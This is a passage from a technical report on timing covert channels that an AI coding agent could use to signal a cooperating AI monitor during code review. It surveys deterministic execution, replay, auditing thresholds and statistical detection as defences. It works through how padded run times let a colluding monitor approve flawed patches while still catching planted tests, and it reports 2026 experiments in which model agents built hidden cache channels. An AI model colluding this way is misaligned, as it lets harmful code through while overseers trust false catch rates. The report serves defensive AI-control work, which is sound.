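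*Determinating Timing Channels in Compute Clouds* (Aviram, Hu and colleagues, 2010) builds on Wray's point that reading a timing channel requires two clocks. Partitioning stops the sender from affecting one of them. Aviram and colleagues instead take the other away from the receiver, partly because partitioning limits the hardware sharing that cloud companies depend on. *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (Wu and Ford, 2015) adds that partitioning leads to an arms race, because attackers keep finding more shared parts to exploit. Without a clock, a receiver can't use any of those parts, including ones the defender hasn't found.

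Whether a defender can hide real time from a program depends on what the program needs from outside. Ge and colleagues doubted that this could be done for most programs. An online shop has to exchange messages with other computers all day, and it can learn something about the time from each message. The date library's tests need only a processor, memory and files. They may read today's date, but any fixed date will do.

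### How a deterministic system works

Aviram and colleagues wanted a cloud to work like an early mainframe that processed jobs in batches. Applied to the example review, their design would go roughly like this:

1. The monitor submits a job consisting of the patch, the library and the tests. The company's system adds a starting date and time. The job has no other inputs.
2. The system runs the tests on whatever machines are free, possibly alongside other programs.
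3. When the tests read a clock, they get a figure based on the number of instructions they have executed.
4. If the tests use several threads, the threads can exchange data only at points that the program itself determines.
5. When the tests finish, the system holds the results until the next scheduled release.

The contents of the results then depend only on the inputs, however busy the machines were. The only timing information that can still leak is the job's total running time, and Aviram and colleagues would limit this leak by releasing results once per millisecond, second or minute.

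Threads are the hardest part to control. Suppose x starts at 1 and y at 2, and one thread copies y into x while another copies x into y. On an ordinary computer, both may end up as 1 or as 2, or the values may swap, depending on the order in which the threads read and write. The outcome therefore contains a little information about the threads' speeds, and a program can collect more by having one thread count while another works.

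Aviram and colleagues' experimental operating system, Determinator, gives each thread a private copy of memory and merges the changes when the thread finishes. If one thread sets x to y while another sets y to x, the values always swap. A counting thread doesn't work as a clock, because other threads can't see the count until the counting thread stops, and the program determines where it stops. A program can wait for a particular thread to finish but can't detect which of several finished first.

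*Efficient System-Enforced Deterministic Parallelism* (Aviram, Weng and colleagues, 2010) compares Determinator with Linux on a twelve-core computer. Programs whose threads rarely exchanged data ran nearly as fast on Determinator as on Linux, and sometimes faster. One ran more than twice as fast, for reasons the researchers hadn't established. Programs whose threads frequently exchanged data ran more slowly than on Linux. The researchers also ran Determinator across several machines in a cluster.

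The prototype had no networking or permanent storage and held at most 256 files of up to four megabytes each, so a company couldn't have moved its existing reviews onto it. Aviram and colleagues also tried the easier alternative of removing precise timers from ordinary Linux. This reduced the traffic a web server could handle by about 20%, and programs could still build clocks from threads.

### Deterland and ordinary software

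Wu and Ford wanted the same protection for existing operating systems and programs. Their hypervisor, Deterland, gives each virtual machine an artificial clock that behaves as if the processor executed exactly one instruction per cycle.

To keep such a clock, Deterland has to pause the virtual machine after an exact number of instructions, which Intel processors can't do directly. They stop about 80 instructions late on average, and up to 250 late in the researchers' tests. Deterland therefore sets the processor to stop 250 instructions early and executes the rest one at a time. This stepping added 30% overhead to a computing benchmark when Deterland paused every millisecond, and 5% when it paused every 100 milliseconds.

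Deterland divides the program's work into segments with a fixed number of instructions, and real time into intervals of fixed length. It collects everything the program sends during one segment and releases it at the start of the next interval. As long as each segment finishes on time, the outputs follow a fixed schedule and an outside observer learns nothing from their timing. A late segment leaves a gap in the schedule, so the observer can learn at most one bit per interval.

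With intervals of a millisecond, the limit is 1,000 bits per second. Wu and Ford estimated the leakage on their benchmarks at about 100 bits per second, mostly by counting missed deadlines, and thought that much of this was noise. They considered it unlikely that an attacker could get close to the limit, except perhaps with help from code planted in the program under attack. Code reviewers have to plan for that exception because the agent writes the program. A monitor that watches every interval of a forty-second run might in principle receive 40,000 bits, or 400 if the company chose intervals of 100 milliseconds. It would receive far less information from a single result released at a fixed time at the end.

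Missed deadlines can also reintroduce a contention signal. Deterland keeps artificial time close to real time, so after a late segment it tells the virtual machine how many intervals have elapsed. If the agent's other programs slow the monitor's tests enough to miss a deadline, the tests can detect the delay from that number. The company can prevent this by making segments so short that they always finish on time, even on a busy machine. Wu and Ford note that this setup leaks no timing information but probably leaves much of the processor unused. That gives up part of the advantage over partitioning, though the operator can run another virtual machine while one is waiting.

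How much ordinary software slows down depends mostly on how often it waits for a disk or a network. Programs that mainly computed slowed down little. Each disk request took two to three intervals, so a program that waited for every request ran about ten times slower with one-millisecond intervals and almost stopped with intervals longer than ten milliseconds. Databases that kept several requests going at once lost no more than 60% of their throughput with one-millisecond intervals. Each virtual machine can also use only one processor, so a company that normally runs its 200 tests in parallel would have to split them among several virtual machines.

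### StopWatch's median of three

StopWatch, introduced earlier for its virtual clock, also has to handle disk and network messages, which arrive at real times and which a program could use as a second clock. The system, described in *Mitigating Access-Driven Timing Channels in Clouds using StopWatch* (Li, Gao and Reiter, 2013), runs three copies of every virtual machine on three hosts, placed so that no other virtual machine shares more than one host with them. For each event, it takes the median of the three copies' times and uses that time for all of them. It also sends outputs at the median time.

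Two copies wouldn't be enough, because one of them might share a host with the sender and the system couldn't identify which. With three copies, the median time either comes from an undisturbed copy or lies between the times of two undisturbed copies.

A short calculation shows how much this helps. Let F be the chance that an undisturbed copy has finished by some time x, and G the chance that a disturbed copy has. Without StopWatch, the sender changes what the receiver sees by F − G. The median has arrived by time x if at least two copies have finished by then, so for three independent copies the difference becomes

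2F(1 − F) × (F − G).

The factor 2F(1 − F) is at most 1/2, and it is close to zero once an undisturbed copy has almost certainly finished. The receiver therefore learns hardly more from a very long slowdown than from a moderate one.

Suppose undisturbed runs of the tests take 40 seconds on average with a spread of half a second, and the agent's other work slows one of the three copies by four seconds. The disturbed copy almost always finishes last, so the median is the later of the two undisturbed times, which averages about 40.3 seconds. The four-second delay therefore shifts the median by only 0.3 seconds, and a one-minute delay wouldn't shift it any further. A monitor could still detect 0.3 seconds by averaging enough runs. In a similar case, where a neighbour doubled the average delay, Li and colleagues found that an attacker needed almost a hundred times as many observations as without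 StopWatch.

The calculation assumes that only one copy is disturbed. Two agents' virtual machines could each share a different host with the monitor's tests, and if both slowed their hosts at once, the median would come from a disturbed copy. This is realistic because many copies of one model may be working for the same company. Wu and Ford make a related criticism of StopWatch, arguing that it can't eliminate or bound these channels because attackers can still learn by probing several of a victim's virtual machines.

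StopWatch also triples the computing work. Network-heavy programs took up to 2.8 times as long as on an unmodified system, and computing benchmarks took up to 2.3 times as long, depending on how much they used the disk. StopWatch can still need fewer hosts than giving each virtual machine its own. If a host has room for twenty copies and the company has enough hosts to keep neighbours apart, each host supports at most about seven virtual machines instead of one.

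### What happens to the padded function

None of these systems hides the padded date function. In StopWatch, all three copies run the same patch and take about 44 seconds, so the median is also about 44 seconds. The instruction-based clocks in Determinator and Deterland show the padding exactly, as does StopWatch's virtual clock.

Deterministic execution can make this kind of signal much stronger. Without noise, the monitor reads every run correctly the first time and can distinguish far more messages. If the tests execute a billion instructions per second of artificial time and the monitor can see the exact count, the range from 40 to 44 seconds has about four billion possible values, or nearly 32 bits, compared with 8.6 bits for a duration printed to the hundredth of a second.

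The agent would have to control the count very precisely to use all of that, and determinism makes this easier. If both sides use the same deterministic system, the agent can run the tests itself and see the exact count the monitor will get from the same tests. The monitor's own tests would have a different count, which the agent couldn't check in advance.

The exact count is just as useful to an auditor, who can run the library with and without the patch to learn how many instructions the patch added. A human or another program still has to judge whether the extra work serves a purpose.

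The company therefore has to hide the instruction count from the monitor, or give it only a coarse figure, while keeping the exact count for auditors. Removing the count from the report isn't enough if the monitor can set instruction limits. Determinator lets a program start another with a maximum number of instructions, so that an endless loop can't block everything. But a monitor could repeat the tests with different limits and note which ones let them finish. Each attempt can halve the remaining range, so about 32 attempts would find the exact count among four billion possible values. The company should set the limit itself and keep it the same for every review.

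Instead of counting instructions, a deterministic clock could move forward by a fixed step each time the program reads it. The needless work in the date function would then leave the printed duration unchanged, because the function doesn't read the clock. A test that repeatedly checks the time until two seconds have passed would eventually finish, whereas on a stopped clock it would run forever. The agent could still change the duration by adding clock readings to the patch, but a reviewer can find those more easily than an inefficient calculation. Results would still have to leave at fixed times, because the extra work takes real time.

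### Tools a company can use

Determinator and Deterland were research prototypes. The academic tool DetTrace and Meta's Hermit aim to make unmodified Linux programs deterministic. They intercept requests to the operating system and control the program's clock readings, random numbers and thread order. Every interception takes time, so tests that mostly compute should slow down less than tests that constantly open files. Replies from the internet can still differ between runs, so the company has to block them or supply recorded ones.

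Another option is WebAssembly, a portable format for programs that run inside separate software called a runtime. A WebAssembly program has no direct access to a clock unless the runtime provides one. Some runtimes can also count instructions and stop the program at a limit (metering), though counting adds some overhead. The company would have to compile the library and its tests to WebAssembly and do without threads that share memory, which would be easier for a date library than for a large application with many dependencies.

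Developers often want determinism to reproduce bugs, and a tool built for this may not withstand a program that tries to get around it. Aviram and colleagues criticized the deterministic thread schedulers available in 2010 because they worked for a well-behaved program but couldn't stop a hostile one from escaping. A company would need to test any of these tools against code written to find a real clock.

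The debugging tool rr, which began at Mozilla, lets the first run vary and records it so that developers can replay it. *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) explains that rr saves the results of nondeterministic system calls and the order in which threads and processes run. The logs can become large, and because rr runs threads one at a time, programs that depend on parallel work run much slower. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017) reports that the extra time and storage were mostly not a problem for users whose programs did little work in parallel.

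Such tools also need ongoing maintenance. By 2017, rr had been mostly feature-complete for at least two years, and its developers were concentrating on keeping it working as processors, Linux and applications changed. A company that bases its reviews on a replay tool or a deterministic container needs to know that the tool is still maintained, because an update to the processor or operating system could introduce a source of variation that the tool doesn't control.

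### Recording a run and replaying it

Record and replay repeats one particular run exactly. (Some work on AI agents uses the term more loosely. In *Get Experience from Practice* (2025), an agent replays a generalised version of an earlier task, and the steps can differ.) The exact kind works like this:

1. The recorder saves the state from which the program starts, including its files.
2. The program runs. Whenever it receives something that its own code doesn't determine, such as a clock reading, a random number or a network message, the recorder logs the value and the point in the program where it arrived.
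3. If the program has several threads, the recorder either logs when the computer switches between them or forces the switches to happen at fixed points.
4. To replay the run, the system starts from the saved state and executes the program's instructions again. At each logged point, it supplies the logged value.
5. The program produces the same outputs in the same order, and the system doesn't send its messages to the outside world a second time.

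A company could replay a recording to save work or to check exactly what the agent saw. The agent runs the tests in its own sandbox, a recorder saves the run, and the monitor replays it. Activity on the monitor's machine can't change the clock readings in the replay, because they come from the recording.

But the log also contains the agent's timings. If the agent's tests started at 10:00:00 and finished at 10:00:44, the test program will print 44 seconds in every replay, even if the replay takes only 30 seconds. Those four extra seconds may come from the padded function, or from another program that was slowing the agent's machine during the recording. In the second case, the recording preserves a contention signal that would otherwise have disappeared when the run ended, and the monitor can read it weeks later on another machine.

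The log records each clock reading separately, so it can hold much more information than a single duration. A reading in microseconds has a million possible values for the fraction of a second, or about 20 bits. If the test program reads the clock before and after each of the 200 tests, those fractions can hold about 8,000 bits. An agent that affects the readings only by changing the speed of its code could control far fewer bits, but one that could edit the log could choose every digit, so the company has to run the recorder outside the agent's control.

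The company also has to normalise the recording before the monitor uses it, by replacing the agent's clock readings with values that don't depend on what happened on the agent's machine. It could derive these values from instruction counts, or increase them by a fixed step at each reading. Random numbers should come from a source the company controls, and thread switches should occur at fixed points, since their original order may depend on contention too.

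Changing a clock reading can make the program behave differently. For example, a test with a two-second timeout might have timed out in the recording but not with the new values. From then on, the program may request inputs that the log doesn't contain. It is therefore safer to make the original recording in a deterministic sandbox, or to take only the inputs that the tests need from an old recording and use them in a new deterministic run with normalised clocks.

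### Replaying the timing as well

Ordinary replay repeats what a program does but not how long it takes. In *Detecting Covert Timing Channels with Time-Deterministic Replay*, Chen, Moore and colleagues (2014) replayed a recorded virtual machine and found that some parts ran slower than the original and others ran faster, for instance because the replay skipped the time spent waiting for input. They then built Sanity, which runs Java programs and reproduces their timing on replay, so that an auditor can compare how long a program took with how long it should have taken.

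Even a simple program's running time varies a lot on an ordinary computer. When Chen and colleagues timed a program that filled four megabytes of memory with zeros, the slowest run took nearly three times as long as the fastest. Their system, Sanity, removes as many causes of variation as it can. It gives the program its own processor core, handles interrupts on a second core, empties the caches before the program starts and uses the same physical memory each time. It also makes every disk request take the longest expected time. Sanity uses the same sequence of memory accesses to record a value as to replay one, so the recorder affects the timing equally in both cases.

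The researchers made 100 one-minute recordings of a file server and replayed each one. 97% of the replays lasted within 1% of the original time, and the largest difference was 1.85%. The logs grew by only about 20 kilobytes a minute, most of it incoming network messages. If the same accuracy held for the 40-second test run, the replay would be within about 0.74 seconds of the original. A four-second slowdown caused by another program would stand out, but a half-second one might not.

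Chen and colleagues used Sanity to look for covert channels in the timing of the server's replies. They added delays in four different ways and compared Sanity with four statistical tests that look for unusual patterns. They scored each method by how well it separated recordings with a channel from recordings without one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Sanity scored 1 on all four channels. On the hardest one, where the server sent one bit in every 100 packets, the statistical tests scored between 0.53 and 0.81. The auditor doesn't need to know how the sender encodes its message, because any delay that the replay doesn't reproduce is suspicious.

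This works only if the auditor has a trustworthy copy of the program to replay. In the experiments, the researchers added delays with a special feature of the Java system, which they could switch on and off without changing the server's code. They replayed a clean copy, so the replay didn't include the added delays. In a code review, the suspicious delay may be in the patch itself, in which case replaying the patch reproduces the delay and the two timings agree. The method can therefore detect contention, or interference from a program outside the recording, but it can't show whether the date function does needless work. Using the old version of the library as the clean copy wouldn't settle this, because an honest patch can also change how long the tests take.

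Sanity was a prototype and lacked the compiler that normally speeds up Java programs while they run. On five numerical benchmarks, its running time ranged from about the same as that of Oracle's standard Java system to more than 130 times as long. Chen and colleagues expected that adding such a compiler would close part of the gap. Replay also needs a machine of the same type as the original. This is simple for a company that owns its servers but may be difficult months later in a rented cloud.

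### The example review in three kinds of run

The table compares an ordinary run, a deterministic run whose clock counts instructions, and a replay of a recording from the agent's machine that keeps the original clock readings. In all three, the tests take 40 seconds without padding or interference, each of which adds four seconds.

| | Ordinary run | Deterministic run | Replay of the agent's recording |
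|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 200 passes | 200 passes | 200 passes |
| Printed duration, no signal | About 40 seconds, varying slightly | Exactly 40 seconds every time | About 40 seconds, with the same digits in every replay |
| Printed duration, padded function | About 44 seconds, varying slightly | Exactly 44 seconds every time | About 44 seconds, with the same digits in every replay |
| Printed duration, another program slows the monitor's tests | About 44 seconds | Exactly 40 seconds | About 40 seconds, as recorded |
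| Printed duration, another program slowed the agent's tests | About 40 seconds | Exactly 40 seconds | About 44 seconds, as recorded |
| Delay before the tool answers | Shows padding and interference with the monitor's tests | Shows both, unless results leave at a fixed time | Shows both, unless results leave at a fixed time; replay may skip waits |

The company can correct the recorded 44 seconds in the fifth row by normalising the clock readings. To hide the padded function's 44 seconds, it has to withhold the duration or use a clock that doesn't count the extra instructions.

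## Tolerating and auditing slow channels, and whether a few bits matter

A monitor with its own machine, a deterministic clock and results that arrive at fixed times can still learn a little when a result comes late. Preventing this may cost more than a company wants to pay. The company could instead accept any channel that is slow enough and watch for signs that somebody is using it. The US Defense Department adopted this policy in the 1980s for computers that held classified information.

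### The Defense Department's thresholds

The department published its criteria for evaluating secure computers in 1985. One section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, sets three levels:

- A channel that can carry more than 100 bits per second has a "high" rate. Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and the department thought it wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device displayed it.
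- A channel that carries less than one bit per second is acceptable in most settings.
- Wherever possible, a system should be able to audit any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds.

The main reason for tolerating slow channels is that many are part of a system's basic design, and slowing them further also slows honest users. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, analysed a database that accepts an update only if all its users agree, so one user can signal to another by agreeing or refusing. Random refusals would hide the signal. With fifteen users who each refuse a fifth of the time, their formulas give a capacity of about 0.03 bits per attempt instead of one bit, but an honest update needs 28 attempts on average. They concluded that nobody can completely remove covert channels from systems like this, a view that Australia's DST Group later called reasonable.

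Gligor, in the 1993 guide to covert channels, conceded that no specific policy justified the figures of 0.1 and 1 bit per second. The right limit depends on what a system holds. In his first example, a computer processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of crops, each about two million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second takes more than three minutes to leak one image, and an hour of leaking exposes less than 0.2% of the collection. Gligor thought this threat negligible, and an auditor would very probably notice a channel in use for that long. In his second example, a computer generates 64-bit encryption keys valid for about eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second can leak a key in under eleven minutes, so he suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, five million times lower than the rate he accepted for the images.

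Current US government guidance sets no maximum rate for covert channels. Each organisation chooses its own under the control reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*. According to the official commentary in myctrl.tools' *SC-31(2) Maximum Bandwidth*, timing channels usually cannot be removed completely without a significant loss of performance.

The old thresholds would allow most of the signals in the example review. A forty-second run that carries one bit transmits 0.025 bits per second, well below the auditing threshold. A duration printed to the hundredth of a second carries at most 8.6 bits, or about 0.2 bits per second, which is acceptable but should be audited. Separate times for all 200 tests could carry five bits per second or more.

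The result also depends on whether the company counts one review or all of them. At one bit per review, the 100,000 pull requests that OpenAI's reviewer handles in a day would together carry more than one bit per second. But those bits form a long message, such as an encryption key, only if something collects them, and a monitor can't do that if it starts every review with no memory of earlier ones.

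### Auditing as a deterrent

Gligor treated auditing mainly as a deterrent. Users can still signal through a known channel, but they expect somebody to notice. Deterrence works only if the auditor reliably detects real signals and doesn't accuse honest users, which is difficult because the same operations serve honest work and signalling. The auditor can't read the message from the audit record if the sender encrypted it, and may not be able to tell which party sent it. The 1985 criteria required systems to be able to audit storage channels but didn't require this for timing channels, and Gligor thought it impractical to audit some of the timing channels that run through shared hardware.

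A company that reviews code has some advantages over those auditors. It can rerun a patch and get the same padding, and a replay can reveal a delay that came from outside the program. However, deterrence also assumes that the sender behaves differently when it is likely to be caught. A human spy could lose a career and liberty, but experience with human users doesn't settle whether the prospect of an audit changes what an AI model does.

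### Statistical detection

An auditor who can't replay a run can still test whether its timings look ordinary. Gianvecchio and Wang (2007), in *Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, tried this on the gaps between network packets. They reasoned that a covert channel in complex traffic always affects the traffic's entropy, which they measured in two ways.

The entropy test checks how often gaps of each length occur. It sorts the gaps into 65,536 bins, with boundaries set so that ordinary traffic fills the bins equally. Ordinary traffic therefore has the highest possible entropy, and a signal that makes some lengths more common than usual lowers it.

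Their other test checks the order of the gaps, which it sorts into only five bins. In ordinary traffic, each gap depends partly on the gaps before it. Conditional entropy (CE) measures how uncertain the next gap is given the previous ones. If a sender chooses gaps to suit a message, regardless of the previous ones, this uncertainty rises towards its maximum of log₂(5), or about 2.32 bits.

With limited data, many long patterns occur only once, which makes the next gap look perfectly predictable when it isn't. Gianvecchio and Wang therefore used a corrected figure:

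CCE = CE + u × H₁,

where u is the share of patterns that occur only once and H₁ is the entropy of single gaps. The auditor calculates this for patterns of several lengths and keeps the lowest result.

They tried both tests, and two older ones, on three known channels. One channel produced gaps that are rare in ordinary traffic. Another reused gaps from real traffic in a different order. The last added small delays to a person's typing, which lengthened the average gap from 1.264 to 1.274 seconds. Each sample contained 2,000 packets, and the researchers set every test to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary samples. The tests detected these shares of the samples that contained a signal:

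| Test | Unusual gaps | Real gaps in a new order | Small added delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| Corrected conditional entropy | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov (largest difference from ordinary traffic) | 100% | 2% | 1% |
| Regularity (whether the variation stays constant) | 49% | 4% | 2% |

Neither entropy test is enough alone. An auditor who runs both and investigates every alarm detects all three channels, but may get false alarms on up to 2% of ordinary samples.

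Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high for a large review system. Suppose a test had that rate on single patches, and one patch in 10,000 carried a signal. A company that reviews 100,000 patches a day would get about 1,000 false alarms and at most ten true ones. Somebody would have to investigate all of them, and might soon stop taking them seriously.

The test would be less accurate on a single patch, because one review may produce only one duration. The auditor could combine the durations from 2,000 reviews, but a signal in a handful of them would hardly change the result. Gianvecchio and Wang noted that smaller delays would require larger samples. They also used ten million packets of ordinary traffic to set the bins for each type of connection. A company has no equally safe baseline if the same agent wrote all its earlier patches, since some of those may have carried signals too.

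### How much a sender can hide from an auditor

Collecting more data helps against long messages. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) describes a square-root law for many noisy channels, under which a sender who wants to keep the risk of detection low can convey only about √n bits over n uses. *Covert Communications on Poisson Packet Channels* (Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues, 2016) proves a similar law for a sender who slips extra packets into someone else's traffic. Ignoring constants, 10,000 ordinary packets can hide about 100 extra ones, and a million can hide about 1,000. The hidden share falls from 1% to 0.1%, so a sender who wants to stay hidden has to signal less and less often. This supports the policy of tolerating slow channels and auditing them, if only long messages do harm.

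The law has an exception that matters for timing. *Covert Bits Through Queues* (Mukherjee and Ulukus, 2016) showed that a sender can send a message through a queue at a steady rate without detection. Packets reach a queue at random times anyway, so the sender can choose times that carry a message but still look random. In many other channels, a sender with nothing to say stays silent, so any signal departs from the normal pattern.

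In the main case that Mukherjee and Ulukus analysed, the sender and receiver need to share a secret key if the watcher's queue is faster than the receiver's, but not if it is slower. A faster queue gives the watcher a clearer view of the timing. A company can apply this by giving its auditor better timings than its monitor gets.

Two copies of one model may not have a secret key. They share their weights (the numbers learned in training), but the company has those too. Even with the weights, though, the company may not be able to work out which convention the copies would settle on.

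### The small message criterion

Moskowitz and Kang agreed that some covert channels have to be tolerated, but thought it was a mistake to judge them by capacity alone. Capacity is a long-run average, and a short message can do harm long before that average becomes meaningful.

They made the point with a channel whose capacity is zero. The first bit takes one unit of time to send, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. Sending n bits therefore takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, and the average rate,

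n / (2ⁿ − 1),

falls to zero as n grows. But the channel still delivers four bits in fifteen units without an error. An even simpler example is a channel that sends 100 bits perfectly in the first unit of time and only noise afterwards. Its capacity is zero too.

Predictive mitigation has a similar weakness. In the earlier example, it limited the information carried by delays to about 35 bits over 1,000 reviews, but an agent could send the first two of those bits in the first review.

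To cover such cases, Moskowitz and Kang proposed a small message criterion. The designer of a system sets limits on how long a covert message may be, how quickly it may arrive and how accurately it may get through. For example, the designer has to decide whether it matters if a ten-bit message takes a second or a week to arrive. The limits can be tighter for more sensitive information. The designer should still calculate the channel's capacity. Moskowitz and Kang presented the criterion as a guideline for future work and did not suggest values for the limits.

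In *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement*, Carrara and Adams (2016) distinguished fixed-source systems, which are compromised by the leak of a small, fixed amount of information, from continuous-source systems, which are compromised only if information keeps leaking fast enough. They argued that Shannon's capacity is a poor measure of the risk, especially for fixed-source systems. Gligor's computer with the encryption keys is fixed-source, and so is a code review, because its verdict can depend on a single bit.

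For the example review, a company might decide that one bit must never get through with more than 55% accuracy, when guessing gives 50%. If the agent uses four seconds of padding and the company relies on noise, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 16 seconds, or about 64 seconds if the monitor can average sixteen runs. Returning every result at a fixed time meets the limit with much less overhead, as long as the tests finish on time and the monitor can't read a duration anywhere else.

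### One bit and the monitor's catch rate

One bit could do a lot of damage if it signaled to the monitor whether a flawed patch was a test. A company can't count the harmful patches that its monitor missed, but it can plant patches with known flaws and count how many the monitor rejects. This catch rate is a good estimate for real patches only if the monitor treats planted and real ones alike.

Suppose the agent pads its own flawed patches by half a second, and the planted patches, which come from somewhere else, have no padding. A cooperating monitor approves every patch that it takes for the agent's and judges all the others honestly. If an honest monitor rejects a share h of flawed patches, and the cooperating monitor misreads the signal with probability p, then

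measured catch rate = h(1 − p), and real catch rate = h × p.

For an honest catch rate of 90%, the earlier examples give these results:

| Signal | Chance of misreading it | Measured catch rate | Real catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a second of padding, one run | 31% | 62% | 28% |
| Half a second of padding, average of sixteen runs | 2.3% | 88% | 2% |
| Four seconds of padding, one run | 0.003% | 90% | Almost 0% |

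The run in the first row carries less than 0.003 bits per second, which is less than a thirtieth of the rate at which the Defense Department wanted auditing to begin. Yet the company would believe that its monitor catches more than twice as many flawed patches as it does. Even at the 55% accuracy that the company might allow, the believed and actual catch rates would differ by nine percentage points.

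Noise makes this kind of cooperation easier to notice. If the company knows that an honest monitor catches about 90% of planted flaws, a result of 62% should worry it. But a more cautious monitor could limit its approvals of flawed patches to cases where the tests take much longer than usual. With half a second of padding and a rule that misreads only 1% of planted patches, the measured catch rate would be 89% and the real one 82%. The monitor would look normal while the share of flawed patches that got through rose from 10% to 18%.

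The company can make its planted cases harder to distinguish from the agent's real work by adding flaws to patches the agent wrote and leaving any padding in place. This exposes a monitor that approves every patch with the agent's signal. The method fails if the agent signals only when it has introduced a flaw itself, because the patches the company picks will then mostly have no padding. An expert who checks a random sample of approved patches can estimate the number of missed flaws without planting any, but finding rare flaws takes a large sample.

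Tom's Hardware's *Sandboxed AI models secretly talk via GPU rounding errors* describes a November 2026 demonstration in which a model signaled to a cooperating monitor through a shared inference server (a machine that runs the models themselves). The monitor let through all 354 of its partner's attacks while catching about as many planted cases as an honest monitor. The researchers gave the models the protocol in advance, and the signal didn't involve running code. The result is therefore evidence that a monitor's catch rate can be misleading, but it doesn't show that an agent could make it misleading through a patch's run time.

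### The monitor also reads the text

A monitor usually reads the patch too, and the text gives the agent a much larger channel than the run time does. If the agent chooses ten names in its dozen lines of code, each from eight equally natural options, the names can carry 30 bits. One run with half a second of padding can carry 0.11 bits.

Gligor similarly left out channels that only trusted administrators could use, because such people could usually disclose secrets by more effective methods. By the same reasoning, a company that shows its monitor the agent's original text gains very little by hiding the timings. The monitor might not even need a signal, because planted flaws may look different from the agent's usual work. For such a system, the objection seems right, and the company should deal with the text before it pays for special clocks or separate machines.

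The timing path becomes important when the company rewrites the text before the monitor sees it. Renaming the variables erases the 30 bits in the names but leaves the padding, because the rewriting program often can't tell which work is unnecessary. Replacing the whole function with a simpler one might remove the padding, but the monitor would no longer be testing the code the company intends to use.

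A company could have one monitor read the patch and another judge it only by its behaviour, so that neither has all the information. The second monitor would get the test results, the printed output and whatever timings the sandbox reveals. If the company reduces the output to a list of passes and failures, a duration could carry more hidden information than anything else in the report.

Timing can also matter when someone else inspects the text. An engineer or a second AI system might notice a strange comment, and the patch stays in the company's records, where anyone can examine it later. Inspectors are less likely to catch a signal hidden in the choice between two sensible names, so text may still be the easier channel to use unless the company also rewrites it. They could also find the needless work in the padded function, but it may look like ordinary inefficiency. A contention signal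 from the agent's other programs leaves no trace in the patch.

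## Whether language models can send and read such signals

For a monitor to approve a partner agent's flawed patches because the tests ran long, the agent must be able to produce the signal, the monitor must be able to read it, and both must do so without being asked. Experiments from 2026 show that some models can send and read timing signals on request. The evidence on what models do without being asked comes from easier kinds of communication.

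### Producing a signal

A model that can repair a date function needs no special skill to pad it with four seconds of needless work. If the agent can run the tests in its own sandbox, it can time them and adjust the padding until the difference is large enough. Otherwise it has to guess the speed of the monitor's machine. A wrong guess matters little if the agent only needs to signal "normal" or "much slower", but it matters more if the agent wants nine distinct durations.

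It's harder for the agent and the monitor to agree on what the padding means. Two copies of the same model might both settle on "slow means approve", but they might instead choose opposite meanings, or none. The agent usually can't tell during a review whether the monitor understood.

A contention signal needs more skill, since both sides have to run suitable programs at the right time.

### OpenAI's tests of October 2026

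On 23 October 2026, OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a post about how it contains models during training and evaluation. The company had used its strongest models to attack the environment's boundaries, and part of the post covers communication between isolated tasks. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026), OpenAI placed agents in separate microVMs (small virtual machines) on shared hosts and asked them to exchange made-up secrets. The agents had no network connection to each other and no shared files they could write to.

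They succeeded by using the processor cache. The tests also turned up channels through three other shared resources:

- storage
- processor time in a shared execution container
- a cache of TLS certificates, which websites use to prove their identity, in the offline copy of the web that OpenAI had built for its agents

The first two resemble channels that researchers had already built between conventional programs. The certificate cache belongs to a shared service, so putting the agents on different machines wouldn't necessarily close that channel.

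OpenAI gave the agents the infrastructure's source code, its configuration details and documents describing possible weaknesses. In most of the communication tests, it also pointed them to the channel or gave them a protocol. The agents that used the processor cache apparently did more of the work themselves, since Tom's Hardware reports that they agreed on a protocol beforehand and credits them with devising the encoding. In the example review, an agent and a monitor would have no such agreement unless their shared training supplied it.

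The agents were also unusually capable, running on some of OpenAI's best models, including the then unreleased GPT-6 Astra Cyber. The whole exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens, but most of them may have gone to its other goals of reaching the live internet and crossing an internal security boundary, so we can't tell from the total how much effort one channel took.

Most of the channels were slow and hard for the models to exploit. Tom's Hardware gives no rates, so its account doesn't show how close the agents came to the 45 kilobytes per second that conventional programs achieved through the cache in 2017. The difference may not matter much for a code review, since one bit can be enough.

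The cache test is good evidence that capable models can send and read a contention signal when that is their task. The receiving agent read the signal by running a program that timed memory accesses, and a monitor would have to run similar code during the review. The test doesn't show whether a monitor would notice and interpret a signal while judging a patch.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI disclosed and fixed vulnerabilities in several virtual machines and added checks to its monitoring systems for models trying to collaborate. It also allows only authorised agents to communicate. Two virtual machines can still share a cache even if agents can't escape from either one, so defence against that channel depends largely on the monitoring checks. These are more likely to catch a program that repeatedly times memory than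 a date function that does some unnecessary computation.

Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) also reports that outside evaluators had not verified all of the fixes. OpenAI has since included attacks by its most capable models in its safety case for proceeding with training and evaluation. These attacks should at least show whether later models find the slow channels easier to use.

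### Reading a duration and sensing a delay

If the test program prints that the run took 44 seconds, the monitor can read the figure as easily as any other text. The monitor then needs a baseline for comparison, which it can get by running the tests on the library without the patch.

Without a timestamp or another clock, the monitor can't detect the delay. It might still report that a command took a long time, but it would be guessing from the kind of command it ran.

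A model could in principle pick up a signal from changes in its own computation, as in the demonstration on a shared inference server. However, Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers used a helper model trained to spot the signal. Such a signal comes from the machine that runs the model, so it wouldn't reveal how long the date library's tests took in a sandbox.

A company might remove the duration from the tool's report but overlook the accurate modification times on the files that the tests write. If the tests write one file at the start and another at the end, the monitor can subtract one time from the other to recover the duration. The company therefore has to control the clock that stamps the files as well as the one that programs read.

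### A timing leak in an audit

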